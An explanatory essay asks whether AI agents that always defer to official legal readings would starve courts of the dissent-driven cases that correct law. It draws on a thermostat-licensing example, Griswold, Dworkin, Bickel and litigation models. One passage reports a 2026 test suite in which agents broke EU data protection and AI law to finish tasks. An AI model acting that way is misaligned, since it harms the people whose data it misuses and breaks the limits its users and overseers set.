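# Would law stop developing if AI systems always deferred to official readings of it?

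## What is the worry about AI systems that always defer?

Legislatures write laws in general words, and courts work out much of what those words mean one dispute at a time, after somebody has acted and somebody else has objected. Many of these disputes begin when a person or firm does what officials say the law forbids, and then argues in court that the officials have misread the law or that the law is invalid. Sometimes the argument succeeds, and the law changes for everyone.

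AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, could interrupt that sequence at its start. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build agents to refuse illegal orders and illegal means, especially when the agents exercise government power. An agent doesn't fear prison or disgrace, so one that is merely loyal would carry out unlawful orders that a human official might refuse, and immunity rules often shield governments from lawsuits afterwards. The paper uses "law-following AI" to mean both such agents and the policy of requiring them. The worry is that if these agents came to do most of an economy's work, and always accepted officials' readings of the law, courts might see too few disputes to keep correcting those readings.

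### A licensing rule and thousands of obedient agents

Suppose a state statute, passed long before internet-connected thermostats existed, requires an electrician's licence of anyone who "alters the electrical installation of a dwelling". Fitting one of these thermostats means moving a few low-voltage wires from the old device to the new one, and several thousand small firms do this work without a licence. The state's licensing agency then announces in a bulletin that it reads the statute strictly, so that replacing a thermostat counts as altering the electrical installation and requires a licence.

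The statute is a doubtful law, one whose meaning or validity competent lawyers could reasonably dispute. A lawyer for the installers would argue that "electrical installation" refers to the mains wiring. The agency's lawyer would answer that the thermostat circuit is part of the building and that a careless installer can ruin a furnace. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) proposes measuring this kind of doubt with a hypothetical set of reasonable interpreters, who each rely on the text, have legal or practical support for their method, and reason without contradiction. Each interpreter judges whether given conduct complies with the rule. The entropy of their judgments, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of interpreters who give each answer, approximates the rule's ambiguity. If half of them think the unlicensed installer breaks the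 law and half do not, H is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. If nineteen in twenty agree, H is about 0.29 bits. Entropy measures only how much the interpreters disagree, so someone still has to decide who is right.

The bulletin is an official reading, meaning an interpretation of a law by a body with authority to apply it. Deference means acting on the official reading even when one's own reading differs. An installer who thinks the agency is wrong but gives up thermostats anyway is deferring. Lawyers also use the word in a different sense, for the weight that a court gives to an agency's view.

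Suppose first that people run all of these firms. Most of them defer. A few carry on because they never saw the bulletin or think it is mistaken, and the agency fines one of them. The firm contests the fine, and a judge has to decide what "electrical installation" means. If an appeal court sides with the firm, its decision becomes a precedent, a court decision that later courts follow or must take into account, and the work reopens even to firms that never went to court. If a trade association had chosen the firm and paid its lawyers to get the ruling, the lawsuit would have been a test case, a lawsuit or prosecution that someone uses to get a disputed point of law decided.

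A firm could also sue before fitting a single thermostat and ask a court to declare the bulletin wrong. To do that it needs standing, which means a concrete stake in the outcome. A firm that has turned customers away can probably show one, but a law professor who merely dislikes the bulletin cannot. The software itself cannot sue. Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents lack both legal personhood and standing, and that one workaround would be for them to enlist humans.

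Suppose that every firm has handed its quotes, scheduling and ordering to an AI agent. Each agent finds the bulletin, applies it and stops offering thermostat work. The agency has nobody to fine, so no judge ever reads the statute. The bulletin, which one office wrote and no court has checked, settles the matter for the whole state. Some owners may not notice that their firms have stopped offering this work, or know that there was a respectable argument for continuing.

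### Official readings differ, and they conflict

A law may have several official readings of unequal weight, but the instruction "always defer" assumes there is only one. A supreme court's holding binds the courts below it until that court overrules it or lawmakers change the text. A lower court's ruling settles the case for the parties, but a judge elsewhere may disagree with it. In guidance such as the bulletin, an agency tells the public how it means to apply a statute, and a court may reject that view.

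Governments also take legal advice that binds their own staff. In the United States, the president can issue readings of the law that bind the executive branch. The president usually delegates this power to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Many of the rules that bind the executive are, in a phrase O'Keefe and colleagues quote, "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form", so deference on those rules takes few cases away from the courts.

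Official readings of the law can conflict. For example, a trial judge in one county might rule for an installer while the agency keeps its contrary bulletin in force everywhere else. An AI agent working for a firm in that county and another cannot defer until someone has decided which reading takes priority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should settle what the law requires. It might use its own judgment, but it could then reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and being ready to act on them might destabilise the legal order. Or it might act on a prediction of how a court would decide, as long as it does not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence.

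An agent that predicts a court will side with the installers would keep booking thermostat jobs despite the bulletin, and the agency could then fine someone, who could challenge the bulletin in court. An agent that follows the bulletin until a court sets it aside would never give rise to that case. But designing agents to predict rulings only partly solves the problem. Where a supreme court has already ruled and seems likely to stand by its ruling, a predicting agent would obey just as a deferring one does, so cases in which courts overturn their own precedents would become rare under either design.

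Deference also changes how widely each reading applies. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge might alter the law for all law-following AIs at once, which would magnify the effect of any eccentric or mistaken ruling. They suggest that disputes about the law governing such systems go first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. Kolt raises a related concern about agents that draft legislation or judicial opinions. If they all run on a handful of underlying models, their legal views will be highly correlated, which he calls "legal monoculture". The same presumably holds for agents that merely comply with the law, so several thousand thermostat firms using the same few models would not have several thousand independent opinions on the bulletin.

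### The argument in steps

The law can be corrected through cases that arise because someone acted against an official reading of it. We can call this dissent-driven feedback. The argument that obedient AI would weaken this feedback has six steps, of which 3 and 6 are inferences from the others.

| | Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI systems carry out most of the conduct that doubtful laws govern, or people carry it out through them. | Would universal deference stall the law? |
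| 2 | Those systems always defer. | How could an AI obey and still pass on its doubts? |
| 3 | So fewer acts contradict official readings. | How does breaking a law help to change it? |
| 4 | Courts rule only on disputes that someone brings to them. | What happened where courts lost their cases? |
| 5 | No other channel makes up the loss. | What would keep the law developing anyway? Could challenges brought by people replace violations? |
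| 6 | So the law corrects itself less. | What do formal models predict when fewer cases arise? Can obedience itself change what the law requires? |

The claim that AI will mediate most conduct is a forecast. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that organisations could rapidly give agents a large share of the tasks in the economy. But they mean agents that match a human expert at anything done in front of a computer, and they say in their 2025 article that such agents do not yet exist. Their forecast also leaves out physical work. That exception matters less than it seems in the thermostat trade, because the person who does the manual work still gets the customer, the appointment and the parts through the agent.

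AI agents in 2026 do not always defer to the law. Aithos, a Dutch non-profit, runs a test suite called LARA, which places agents in a simulated business with email, customer records, a web browser and a telephone. The agents receive instructions that would ordinarily be harmless but that they can carry out in the test situation only by breaking the EU's AI Act or its data protection law, the GDPR. A panel of AI judges then reads the transcript and decides whether the agent did something prohibited. The tests covered 12 popular models, according to Euronews' *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* (2026). *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026) concludes that instructions, statutes and the providers' own policies do not bind what the agents do. Because the scenarios are adversarial by design, they don't show how often agents break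 the law in ordinary use. The lawbreaking also isn't dissent in any useful sense, since an agent that misuses personal data to finish a job has no rival reading of the GDPR to defend.

The proposal's own advocates do not ask for universal deference either. O'Keefe and colleagues do not necessarily want perfect obedience to every law, and they are open to letting an agent run some legal risk. A shorter piece, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), calls perfect obedience to many laws probably suboptimal and takes no strong position on agents that work for private parties, so the thermostat firms fall outside what it advocates. Private firms could still adopt strict deference without a mandate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) observes that users and developers may prefer law-abiding systems because these reduce their exposure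 to liability. For a cautious developer, the cheapest way to reduce that exposure is plausibly to have the agent follow the strictest official reading it can find.

Even if AI agents always follow official readings, people can still act contrary to those readings. An installer determined to fight the bulletin can take the booking by phone and write the invoice by hand, so an agent's refusal hardly hinders a deliberate test case. Refusals would prevent casual violations by people who had no thought of litigating until they were fined. How much that matters depends on how many important rulings began with such people.

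### Fewer cases, slower change, worse law

To say that the law "corrects itself less" can mean several things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One version of the worry is that courts would decide fewer cases on doubtful laws. But fewer cases need not slow the law's development. The agency might withdraw its bulletin after homeowners complain, or the legislature might exempt low-voltage work. One ruling that every AI agent adopts overnight might even have as much effect as twenty that firms half ignored.

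If AI systems always defer, official readings can stay in force longer before anyone revises them. This is harmless, or even helpful, where the reading was right. If unlicensed installers were in fact ruining furnaces, a court would have upheld the bulletin, and the public lost little besides some certainty because no case was brought. Stable rules also help people plan.

Or it can mean that the law gets worse, which requires some standard of better and worse. One possible standard is the share of official readings in force that a court would reject after hearing full argument. Deference raises that share only if officials make mistakes and nobody else catches them. The share could rise even while the law changed quickly, for example if an agency issued a stricter bulletin every year and no judge stopped it. Concluding that fewer cases would make the law worse therefore requires a claim about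 how often officials err and in which direction, and the six premises contain no such claim.

### Where the worry appears in the literature

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) touches on the problem briefly. It reports on a meeting in Cambridge in August 2025, where more than forty scholars discussed law-following AI. One topic was "automated compliance", in which software complies by itself and no one has to enforce the law afterwards. Participants compared it to perfect enforcement, in which every violation is prevented or punished. People chafe at that even when they approve of the law, as with traffic rules. The report also cites work on what would happen if regulators moved from selective enforcement of the GDPR to automated monitoring of the whole internet. Rules that authorities seldom enforce would start to constrain people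 in ways that legislators never intended. The report concludes that law-following AI should probably not obey "perfectly", at least for many laws. It adds that somebody must choose whether the agents interpret statutes by text or by purpose, and must be comfortable with carrying out that choice on a very large scale. The discussion covers the burden on those who obey but not the supply of cases to the courts.

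Kolt comes closer to this worry when he argues that perfect enforcement by AI could obstruct legal reform, because people who want to challenge a law might face sanctions before they can make their case through the courts. This mechanism differs from the one in the thermostat example. Someone who is punished can at least contest the penalty and ask a judge to interpret the statute. Agents that defer prevent the act instead, so there is no defendant to bring the question to court.

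In their survey, Kolt and colleagues favor aligning AI with law rather than with a company's own list of principles, partly because courts test legal rules in real disputes and precedent accumulates as a result. But they also warn, among their open questions, that AI systems that never contest entrenched interpretations would bring new and perhaps harder problems. If the quality of law comes partly from people contesting it, then a population of agents that never contests it weakens one of the reasons for choosing law as the standard.

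The most direct statement of the worry is in the research agenda at the end of *Law-Following AI*. Its seventh question asks how rigorously a law-following AI should obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that an agent should probably sometimes be able to take actions it predicts may be unlawful. One reason is that it can be hard to foresee how a law applies to given facts. The other, given in a single sentence, is that "some amount of disobedience is likely necessary for the evolution of legal systems". They cite an article by the legal scholar Bart Custers on the right to break the law, but do not say how much disobedience is necessary, by whom, or of which laws.

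## How does breaking a law help to change it?

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how disobedience would help legal systems evolve. The familiar way is through the courts, where the lawbreaker is only one of several people who have to act before the law changes.

### From an act to a precedent

Suppose one of the installers reads the bulletin, disagrees with it and fits a thermostat without a licence. Witnesses can now describe the job to a judge, including how the house was wired and whether the furnace works. Without a real case, a judge interpreting "electrical installation" would have to imagine those details.

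The agency then has to learn of the violation. A customer or a licensed competitor might complain, but many violations go unnoticed and never reach a court. If the agency does find out, an official decides whether to impose a fine. She may decide not to because the sum is small, or because she suspects that the agency would lose. Either way, the bulletin stays in force and no court tests it.

The owner of the firm can also choose whether to pay the fine or fight it. If the fine is $300 and a lawyer costs $5,000, paying is cheaper, unless he expects to fit many more thermostats. If he fights, the judge therefore gets a rough idea of what the rule costs the people it applies to. Fighting also brings in new arguments, because the agency's lawyers wrote the bulletin without an opponent and the owner's lawyer is paid to find its weak points. She might discover that an older statute uses "electrical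 installation" to mean only the mains wiring.

Judges don't always consider such arguments. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes the trials of Americans who openly refused the draft, at great personal sacrifice, and cited the Nuremberg principle that complicity in a war crime is itself a crime. Federal judges in Connecticut, Illinois and elsewhere excluded that defence. When a judge did let a defendant explain his opposition to the war, the explanation counted only as evidence of character or motive, mainly for sentencing.

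Even a sympathetic judge may decide the thermostat case on a side issue, such as the agency having sent the fine to the wrong address. If he does interpret the statute, a binding precedent normally still requires an appeal, and an agency that lost at trial may accept the defeat rather than risk a ruling that binds it across the state. It can therefore take many violations to produce one precedent, and anything that reduces violations also reduces the number of trials, appeals and precedents that follow.

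### Connecticut's contraception ban

In the 1960s the US Supreme Court twice considered an 1879 Connecticut statute that made it a crime to use contraceptives, and it ruled on the statute's validity only after two people had openly broken the law. Connecticut could also punish anyone who helped, which put doctors at risk. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), married patients and their doctor, C. Lee Buxton, asked for a declaration that the ban was unconstitutional. The women had medical reasons to avoid pregnancy, and Buxton wanted to be free to advise them, but none of them faced a charge.

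The Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the ban was valid. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for four of the nine justices, noted that Connecticut shops sold contraceptives openly and that the state seemed to have brought only one prosecution since 1879. He saw no real threat to these patients, and so no dispute for a court to resolve. Justice William Brennan, who cast the fifth vote, thought the true controversy was over birth-control clinics, which the state had stopped, and that the Court could wait until that controversy arose again.

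Within months, in November 1961, Buxton opened a clinic in New Haven with Estelle Griswold, who ran the Planned Parenthood League of Connecticut. The police soon arrested them, and a court convicted them of helping married couples to use contraceptives and fined them $100 each. Connecticut's higher courts upheld the convictions. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed them by seven votes to two and held that the state's ban on using contraceptives violated a right of privacy in marriage.

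The two cases involved the same statute and largely the same constitutional objections, and Buxton was a party to both. They differed because by 1965 a clinic had seen patients and the state had punished the people who ran it. Decades of private disobedience had not led to such punishment, because couples used contraceptives at home, out of sight of the police, who were not looking for violations anyway. Meanwhile, the ban still deterred people from opening clinics, and women who would have relied on one went without its advice.

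The Connecticut cases only partly support the worry about deferential AI. Griswold wanted a prosecution, so scheduling software that refused to book her patients would hardly have stopped her. The Court also chose to insist on a violation. Four justices dissented in *Poe*, and one more vote would have let the patients' case go further without anybody breaking the law. That bears on whether lawsuits by people who have obeyed a law could also help to change it.

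Alexander Bickel, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, cites *Poe* in *Civil Disobedience and the Duty to Obey* (1973) when explaining why American procedure encourages people to act first and litigate afterwards. He says procedural rules tend to require a definite clash between federal law and local practice, not a hypothetical one. He adds that these rules are not rigid and that people can sometimes win without provoking a confrontation, but defying the local authorities is often the surest way to bring in the federal ones.

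### Dworkin on doubtful law

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a reason for tolerating disobedience that depends less on American procedure. His *On Not Prosecuting Civil Disobedience* (1968, reprinted in 1989) discusses men who refused the Vietnam draft out of conscience. Dworkin rejected the popular argument that the government had to prosecute them because the law is the law. He said it lumps ordinary criminals together with people who act on their own judgment of a doubtful law. The draft law's validity was unclear, so he thought it was hard to call the resisters unfair for following their own view of it. He added that prosecutors already had discretion to leave cases alone, and that a society harms itself by jailing some of its most law-respecting citizens. He thought that changing the law or adjusting sentences might work better than simply prosecuting.

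Dworkin also argues that disobedience can be valuable in a constitutional system because it gives people a chance to challenge laws whose validity is uncertain. If every citizen who doubted a law still followed the official view of it, society would lose a way to test and improve its law. This argument assumes that officials sometimes misread a doubtful law, that courts can recognise the mistake after hearing argument, and that much of that argument comes from people who acted on a different reading. If everyone deferred, the first two assumptions would still hold, but courts would lose the arguments that such people bring, and the mistakes would remain.

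The usual reply is that a society will fall apart if people pick which laws they obey. Ronald Dworkin granted that no society can tolerate all disobedience, but pointed out that nobody has shown that a society would collapse if it tolerated some (passage reprinted in *Ronald Dworkin (1931–2013)*, The New York Review of Books, 2013).

An AI agent that always defers to official readings of the law acts like the citizen Dworkin warned against. Several of his reasons for leniency do not apply to software, since an installer's scheduling agent has no conscience for a prosecutor to respect, and the state loses no loyal citizen by switching it off. His argument that disobedience tests the law still applies, because it does not depend on the lawbreaker's motives. A court that hears the thermostat case learns as much about the statute whether the owner defied the bulletin on principle or his software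 booked the job because it read the statute differently.

Dworkin's argument doesn't establish how many people need to challenge an official reading of the law. One well-prepared challenger can be enough to overturn a reading, so the law could still be tested even if nearly everyone else deferred. But one challenger brings only one set of facts, and a court that sees only a tidy installation in a new house may write a rule that works badly in old ones.

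### Bickel on disobedience as part of lawmaking

Bickel starts from how American institutions respond when people disobey the law. He concludes that legislation and court decisions are stages in a "continual round", with less formal and more unruly stages before and after them.

The freedom rides of 1961 are his example of disobedience that made an existing law effective. Young people rode racially integrated buses into Alabama and Mississippi, where the authorities enforced segregation. Federal law already clearly forbade segregation in interstate travel, so the riders were obeying federal law when they defied local officials. Riots followed, President Kennedy sent marshals, and the Interstate Commerce Commission eventually issued the missing enforcement rules. An AI booking agent that deferred to the nearest authority would have put the riders in segregated seats. To defer correctly, it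 would have had to decide that Alabama's officials were wrong about the law, and a strict policy of deference is meant to keep AI systems from making that kind of judgment.

The lunch-counter sit-ins were riskier. In February 1960 a group of Black students sat down at segregated counters in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed until the police arrested them. They were trespassing under local laws valid at the time. Bickel says they were betting that those laws would fail when tested in a higher forum. They lost the bet in the courts, since the Supreme Court never declared a constitutional right to equal service in private restaurants, and state courts gave hundreds of students fines or jail terms. But Congress created the right by statute in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Supreme Court then held, in a ruling Bickel considered somewhat strained, that the Act also wiped out convictions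 in non-violent cases still on appeal.

Bickel says that the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 were the direct outcome of demonstrations, some of which were plainly illegal. The illegal demonstrations had also filled the courts with cases. If universal deference had prevented them, there would have been fewer court cases and less pressure on Congress to legislate. This complicates the argument that other channels, such as legislation, could make up for lost court cases.

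Bickel argues that legislators respond to disobedience because it shows how strongly people feel. A vote counts the same whether the voter is desperate or nearly indifferent, and speaking out usually risks little. Someone who risks jail is harder to dismiss, and Bickel thinks that an intense minority may be justified in getting its way over a majority that barely cares. Obedience by software would hide this information. If every thermostat firm's agent complies on the day the bulletin appears, officials see the same perfect compliance whether the owners are content or furious. The owners can still write letters, but a letter is weaker evidence of strong feeling than a willingness to be fined.

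Prohibition shows that a law can fail even after the courts have approved it. Forty-six states ratified the amendment banning alcohol, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1920. Bickel says no more solemn expression of the legal order is imaginable. But people kept drinking, many juries refused to convict, and the country eventually repealed the amendment. He counts this as lawmaking through resistance, outside both courts and legislatures, though he concedes that people often resisted in illegitimate ways. If bars' ordering software had refused to stock whisky, much of the pressure for repeal would have disappeared, and no count of court cases would have shown the effect.

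#### Where Bickel says people must obey

Bickel argues that each person has to limit disobedience to a few important occasions. Someone who wants the freedom to disobey when it matters should, he says, obey at all other times, and never even cross against a no-walk sign for convenience.

Bickel also holds that people must obey court orders issued against them by name, even invalid ones. In 1963 Martin Luther King and others marched in Birmingham, Alabama, in defiance of a local court's order. The Supreme Court upheld their punishment, even though it later found the order invalid. Bickel says they had no duty to obey the invalid statute, but did have a duty to obey the invalid order that a judge had issued under it. He reasons that people under such an order have already had their hearing, and that no legal system could function if it had to keep reopening individual judgments.

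Both limits matter for the design of AI agents. An agent that always obeyed court orders addressed to its user would do little harm to legal development, because the dispute would already be in court and open to appeal. Deference to a general reading such as the licensing bulletin is more damaging, since it can stop the dispute from starting. Rationing is harder to apply to AI agents. A person who decides that one occasion is worth breaking the law for makes only one decision, but if a single model runs the booking agents of three thousand firms and reaches the same conclusion, all of them may start fitting thermostats on the same morning, which would look more like the model's developer repealing the bulletin than like a test case.

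### Perfect enforcement can mean punishment or prevention

Writers on technology have long worried about laws that nobody can break, or that nobody can break unpunished. Kolt cites Jonathan Zittrain's 2008 book *The Future of the Internet—And How to Stop It* for the phrase "perfect enforcement". Kolt notes that officials now detect and punish only some violations because they have limited time and attention. AI agents working for the state could watch far more closely and penalise even trivial breaches. He fears this would obstruct legal reform and make civil disobedience against unjust laws impossible.

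Whether it would also reduce the number of court cases depends on whether the state punishes violations or prevents them. To illustrate how large the difference can be, suppose that 300 firms in the thermostat trade ignore the bulletin. Suppose also that the agency catches one in ten, one in ten of the firms it fines contests the penalty, and one in three of those contests reaches an appeal court. These numbers are invented.

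| Enforcement | Firms still fitting thermostats | Fines | Contested fines | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy, as now | 300 | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| Every violation punished, nobody deterred | 300 | 300 | 30 | 10 |
| Every violation punished, 95% deterred | 15 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Every violation prevented | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these figures, perfect punishment leads to more court cases unless it deters more than 90% of the firms that would otherwise have continued. Even then, the table probably understates the number of appeals. Firms that continue despite a certain fine are likely to be those most convinced that the bulletin is wrong, so more than a tenth of them would fight in court. If all fifteen did, and a third of them reached an appeal court, there would be five appeals instead of 0.5.

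Perfect punishment would also have opened Connecticut's contraception ban to court review, which the state had avoided by hardly ever enforcing it. An automated prosecutor that charged every married couple who used contraceptives would have produced thousands of defendants, and the *Poe* plurality could not have said that the threat of prosecution was unreal. Officials who can choose their cases can avoid the ones they expect to lose, and a system that had to charge everyone would remove that choice.

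Kolt's fear about reform is still reasonable where the penalty ruins people before they reach an appeal court. The firm in the example can survive a $300 fine, but it might not survive losing its business registration for two years. Some of the sit-in students had served their sentences by the time Congress acted, and the Supreme Court's ruling helped only those whose convictions were still on appeal. If AI makes such penalties certain, fewer people will volunteer to break the law, even if the system could in theory produce many cases. Kolt also thinks AI agents might one day decide which laws to enforce and against whom, which would bring back selective enforcement and make it faster. For example, an agency's agent could learn to fine only the firms that never hire lawyers.

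Deference by AI agents belongs in the last row of the table. O'Keefe and colleagues have a strong case for prevention when the act is an unlawful arrest or something worse. But in the thermostat trade, preventing the act also means that no one is fined, contests the fine or appeals.

Even partial deference can have a large effect. If AI agents handle the bookings for 270 of the 300 firms that would have ignored the bulletin, and all of those agents defer, thirty firms remain. At the old rates, those thirty would produce one appeal for every ten bulletins of this kind, instead of one for each. The drop in appeals is smaller if the thirty are unusually stubborn. Formal models of litigation cover in more detail how the mix of disputes affects what courts decide.

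Preventing violations also removes evidence that might have supported the official reading. If unlicensed installers were ruining furnaces, a judge would have seen evidence of the damage at trial. After a few years of universal compliance, neither the agency nor its critics would have recent examples of violations to cite. The agency might keep a needless rule, or repeal a useful one because people had forgotten the accidents it prevents.

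### Most lawbreakers are not trying to test anything

One objection is that very few people break a law because they have their own interpretation of it. People speed because they are late and hide income because they want the money. If AI agents put an end to this ordinary cheating, courts would lose cases they would have learned nothing from.

Bickel accepts part of this. He requires disobedience to rest on a principle that people can plausibly find in the legal order itself, not merely on a wish for advantage. *Keegan v. United States* (1945) is his example of how far courts may go to protect someone who meets that test. Leaders of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, had told members to register for the draft but refuse to serve. They believed that one provision made the whole draft law unconstitutional and that resistance would lead to a ruling on it. A trial court convicted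 them of conspiring to counsel evasion. The Supreme Court called their legal theory "foolish" but reversed the convictions, because the leaders held it sincerely and wanted a court to judge it. If they had told members not to register, that would have been evasion by stealth.

But Bickel is asking when disobedience is legitimate, and a case can clarify the law even if the motive behind it isn't admirable. The thermostat owner contests his fine to save his business, but the appeal court's interpretation of the statute will be just as binding as if he had acted on principle. Bickel says that most litigation comes from differences of opinion about what the law is, and only a small part from refusals to obey what is clearly the law. People often take those differences to court because money is at stake. He also notes that the boundary between interest and principle moves. A few generations before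 he wrote, limits on property rights and even the income tax raised questions of principle, but by 1973 they seemed routine.

For the same reason, counting civil disobedients would miss many of the people who matter here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* (2007) attributes the most widely accepted account of civil disobedience to the philosopher John Rawls. On that account, it is a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies, by people willing to accept the legal consequences. The thermostat owner meets almost none of these conditions. He has no campaign, he may not have made his actions public, and he is in court because he doesn't accept the consequences.

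The objection holds for secret violations and for violations of clear law. Someone who hides income and never gets caught contributes nothing to the interpretation of tax law, and someone caught after forging receipts contributes little more. If agents refused to help either of them, the courts would lose almost no useful arguments. The courts would lose more if agents refused to help with a violation of a doubtful law when officials can see the violation and someone has enough at stake to defend it.

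A developer might therefore tell agents to refuse what is clearly illegal and allow some latitude where the law is doubtful, but whether something is clearly illegal depends on when one looks and which law one consults. In February 1960, a careful lawyer in Greensboro would probably have said without much hesitation that the students could not lawfully stay in their seats after the owner told them to leave, and an agent trained on the same local law would have given the same answer.

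## What do formal models predict when fewer cases arise?

We can't tell whether the law gets better or worse just from how many appeals disappear. Since the 1970s, economists and lawyers have built models that predict which legal rules survive based on who sues and why. Most of these models describe the common law, the rules that judges develop by deciding private disputes over accidents, contracts and property. The models weren't designed with AI in mind, but their results depend on how often someone brings a rule before a judge, and AI agents that defer to official readings would change that rate.

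### Bad rules attract more lawsuits

Paul Rubin and George Priest argued in separate papers in 1977 that litigation can make the law more efficient even if judges don't try to improve it. An efficient rule keeps the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible. Suppose a railway could prevent fires along its track for $100 a year, while the farmer next door would have to spend $1,000 to protect his crops. The efficient rule would make the railway pay for fire damage instead of leaving the loss with the farmer.

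The farmer would pay up to $1,000 a year to escape the bad rule, while the railway would pay at most $100 a year to escape the good one. *AI and the law* (Thompson, 2024) explains Priest's argument through this difference in stakes. People fight harder against bad rules, so judges hear challenges to them more often, and each hearing could change the rule. Even if judges decided at random, bad rules would therefore become rarer over time.

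Rubin's version depends on people who care about future cases. Someone who expects to have only one accident has no reason to pay for a ruling that will help strangers. Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, notes that if everyone in Rubin's model were like this, and both sides agreed about the likely result of a trial, every case would settle and the law would never change. If only one side has a lasting interest, the law tends to move in its favour, whether or not the resulting rule is good. In the thermostat dispute, the licensing agency will face the same question for years, while a two-person firm may care only about this month's fine.

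### A calculation with two rules

Cooter and Kornhauser's *Can Litigation Improve the Law without the Help of Judges* (1980) models the law as moving at random between better and worse rules. According to Miceli's *Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules* (2010), they assumed unbiased judges and found that litigation raises the proportion of good rules but normally leaves some bad ones. Miceli reduces their model to two rules, which makes it simple enough to work through by hand.

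Suppose the words "electrical installation" have one good reading and one bad reading, and one of them is always in force. Each year, someone litigates the reading in force with probability b if it is bad and g if it is good. The court chooses the good reading with probability q, whichever reading was in force before. It therefore replaces a bad reading with probability bq a year and a good reading with probability g(1 − q).

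Let s be the long-run share of time under the good reading. Over a long period, switches in one direction must be as common as switches in the other, so s × g(1 − q) = (1 − s) × bq. Solving for s gives

s = bq / (bq + g(1 − q)).

A bad reading lasts 1/(bq) years on average before a court replaces it. The table applies these formulas to invented numbers, with courts that are right half the time (q = 0.5).

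| Situation | b | g | Mean wait to replace a bad reading | Long-run share of time under the good reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People violate and litigate as now | 0.20 | 0.05 | 10 years | 80% |
| Violations cease and only unrelated disputes remain | 0.02 | 0.02 | 100 years | 50% |
| Both kinds of litigation fall to a tenth | 0.02 | 0.005 | 100 years | 80% |

In the middle row, AI agents have ended all violations, but judges still occasionally have to interpret the statute in other disputes. An insurer and a builder might argue over the same words in a policy, for example. These disputes are equally likely under a good or bad reading, so a bad reading is no longer challenged more often. Correcting it takes ten times as long, and it is in force much more of the time.

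In the bottom row, correction is just as slow, but the share stays at 80% because the bad reading still attracts four times as many challenges as the good one. This is roughly what would happen if 270 of 300 defiant thermostat firms handed their bookings to deferring agents and the other thirty carried on as before. Which row is more realistic depends on who keeps making their own decisions. If the firms that a bad reading hurts most are the ones that rely on agents, the result moves towards the middle row.

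Better judges can offset part of the loss. When b and g are equal, the formula reduces to s = q. If courts choose the good reading 80% of the time, it therefore prevails 80% of the time, even when only unrelated disputes remain, though a bad reading still lasts 62.5 years on average. The argument that deference worsens the law is therefore strongest where courts are unreliable and selective litigation has been the main reason good readings prevail.

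The long-run shares can also be a poor guide to the next few decades. If 80% of a large number of such statutes are under good readings when violations cease, that share falls slowly towards 50%. It is still about 75% after ten years and about 65% after thirty-four. An observer who checked after a decade might reasonably conclude that little had changed.

The bottom row looks safer than it is, though, because its 80% describes law that has already had time to settle. If an agency issues a batch of new bulletins and half are bad, litigation at today's rates would raise the share of good readings to about 72% in ten years, while a tenth of that litigation would raise it to only 54%.

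The formulas no longer apply if nobody litigates at all. As Miceli observes, a court cannot replace a rule that never comes before it, so the mix of good and bad readings stays as it was when litigation stopped.

Deference could also push the law in one direction. If the agency reads the licensing statute too strictly and every installer obeys, no dispute arises, but if it reads the statute too loosely, a homeowner can still sue when an unlicensed installer ruins a furnace. Suppose a strict reading has a 2% chance of being tested in court each year and a loose one has a 10% chance. If courts choose between the two readings at random, with equal odds, the strict reading is in force about 83% of the time in the long run, regardless of which reading is better.

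### Precedents wear out

The two-rule model assumes that a good reading stays good until a court replaces it. Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, instead treat precedents as a capital stock that loses value over time, like a country's machinery. Precedents give people information about which acts the law will punish, and that information becomes less useful as circumstances change, as a ruling about colliding horse-drawn wagons does once people drive cars. Courts renew the stock by deciding new cases, mostly on appeal.

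The stock of useful precedent in year t is L(t) = I(t−1) + (1 − δ)L(t−1), where I is the amount that courts add in a year and δ is the fraction of the stock that goes out of date each year. To take invented numbers, if courts add ten useful precedents on a subject each year and a tenth of the stock goes out of date, the stock levels off at 100. If courts then add only two a year, it falls to about 48 after ten years and eventually to 20. Cases that settle and trials that decide only what happened add little to the stock, because they reveal little about what the law is.

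Landes and Posner tested their approach on the citations in 658 decisions that federal appeals courts issued in 1974 and 1975. The median citation to a Supreme Court ruling was to a case 9.8 years old, and the median for other courts' rulings was 4.3 years. Judges evidently rely heavily on recent decisions, but the ages don't measure obsolescence directly, because the appeals courts were issuing more rulings every year and so recent ones were more plentiful. Citations also miss any precedent so clear that nobody disputes it again. Landes and Posner call this a superprecedent and think it is rare.

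In their theory, a shortage of precedent tends to correct itself. When there is less precedent than people need, each additional ruling becomes more valuable, so people have more reason to seek one. For instance, if nobody knows whether a smart thermostat counts as an electrical installation, somebody will probably end up in court over it. AI agents that defer to official readings would weaken this response, because they would treat the agency's bulletin as the answer even if the statute remained uncertain, and no one would notice a shortage.

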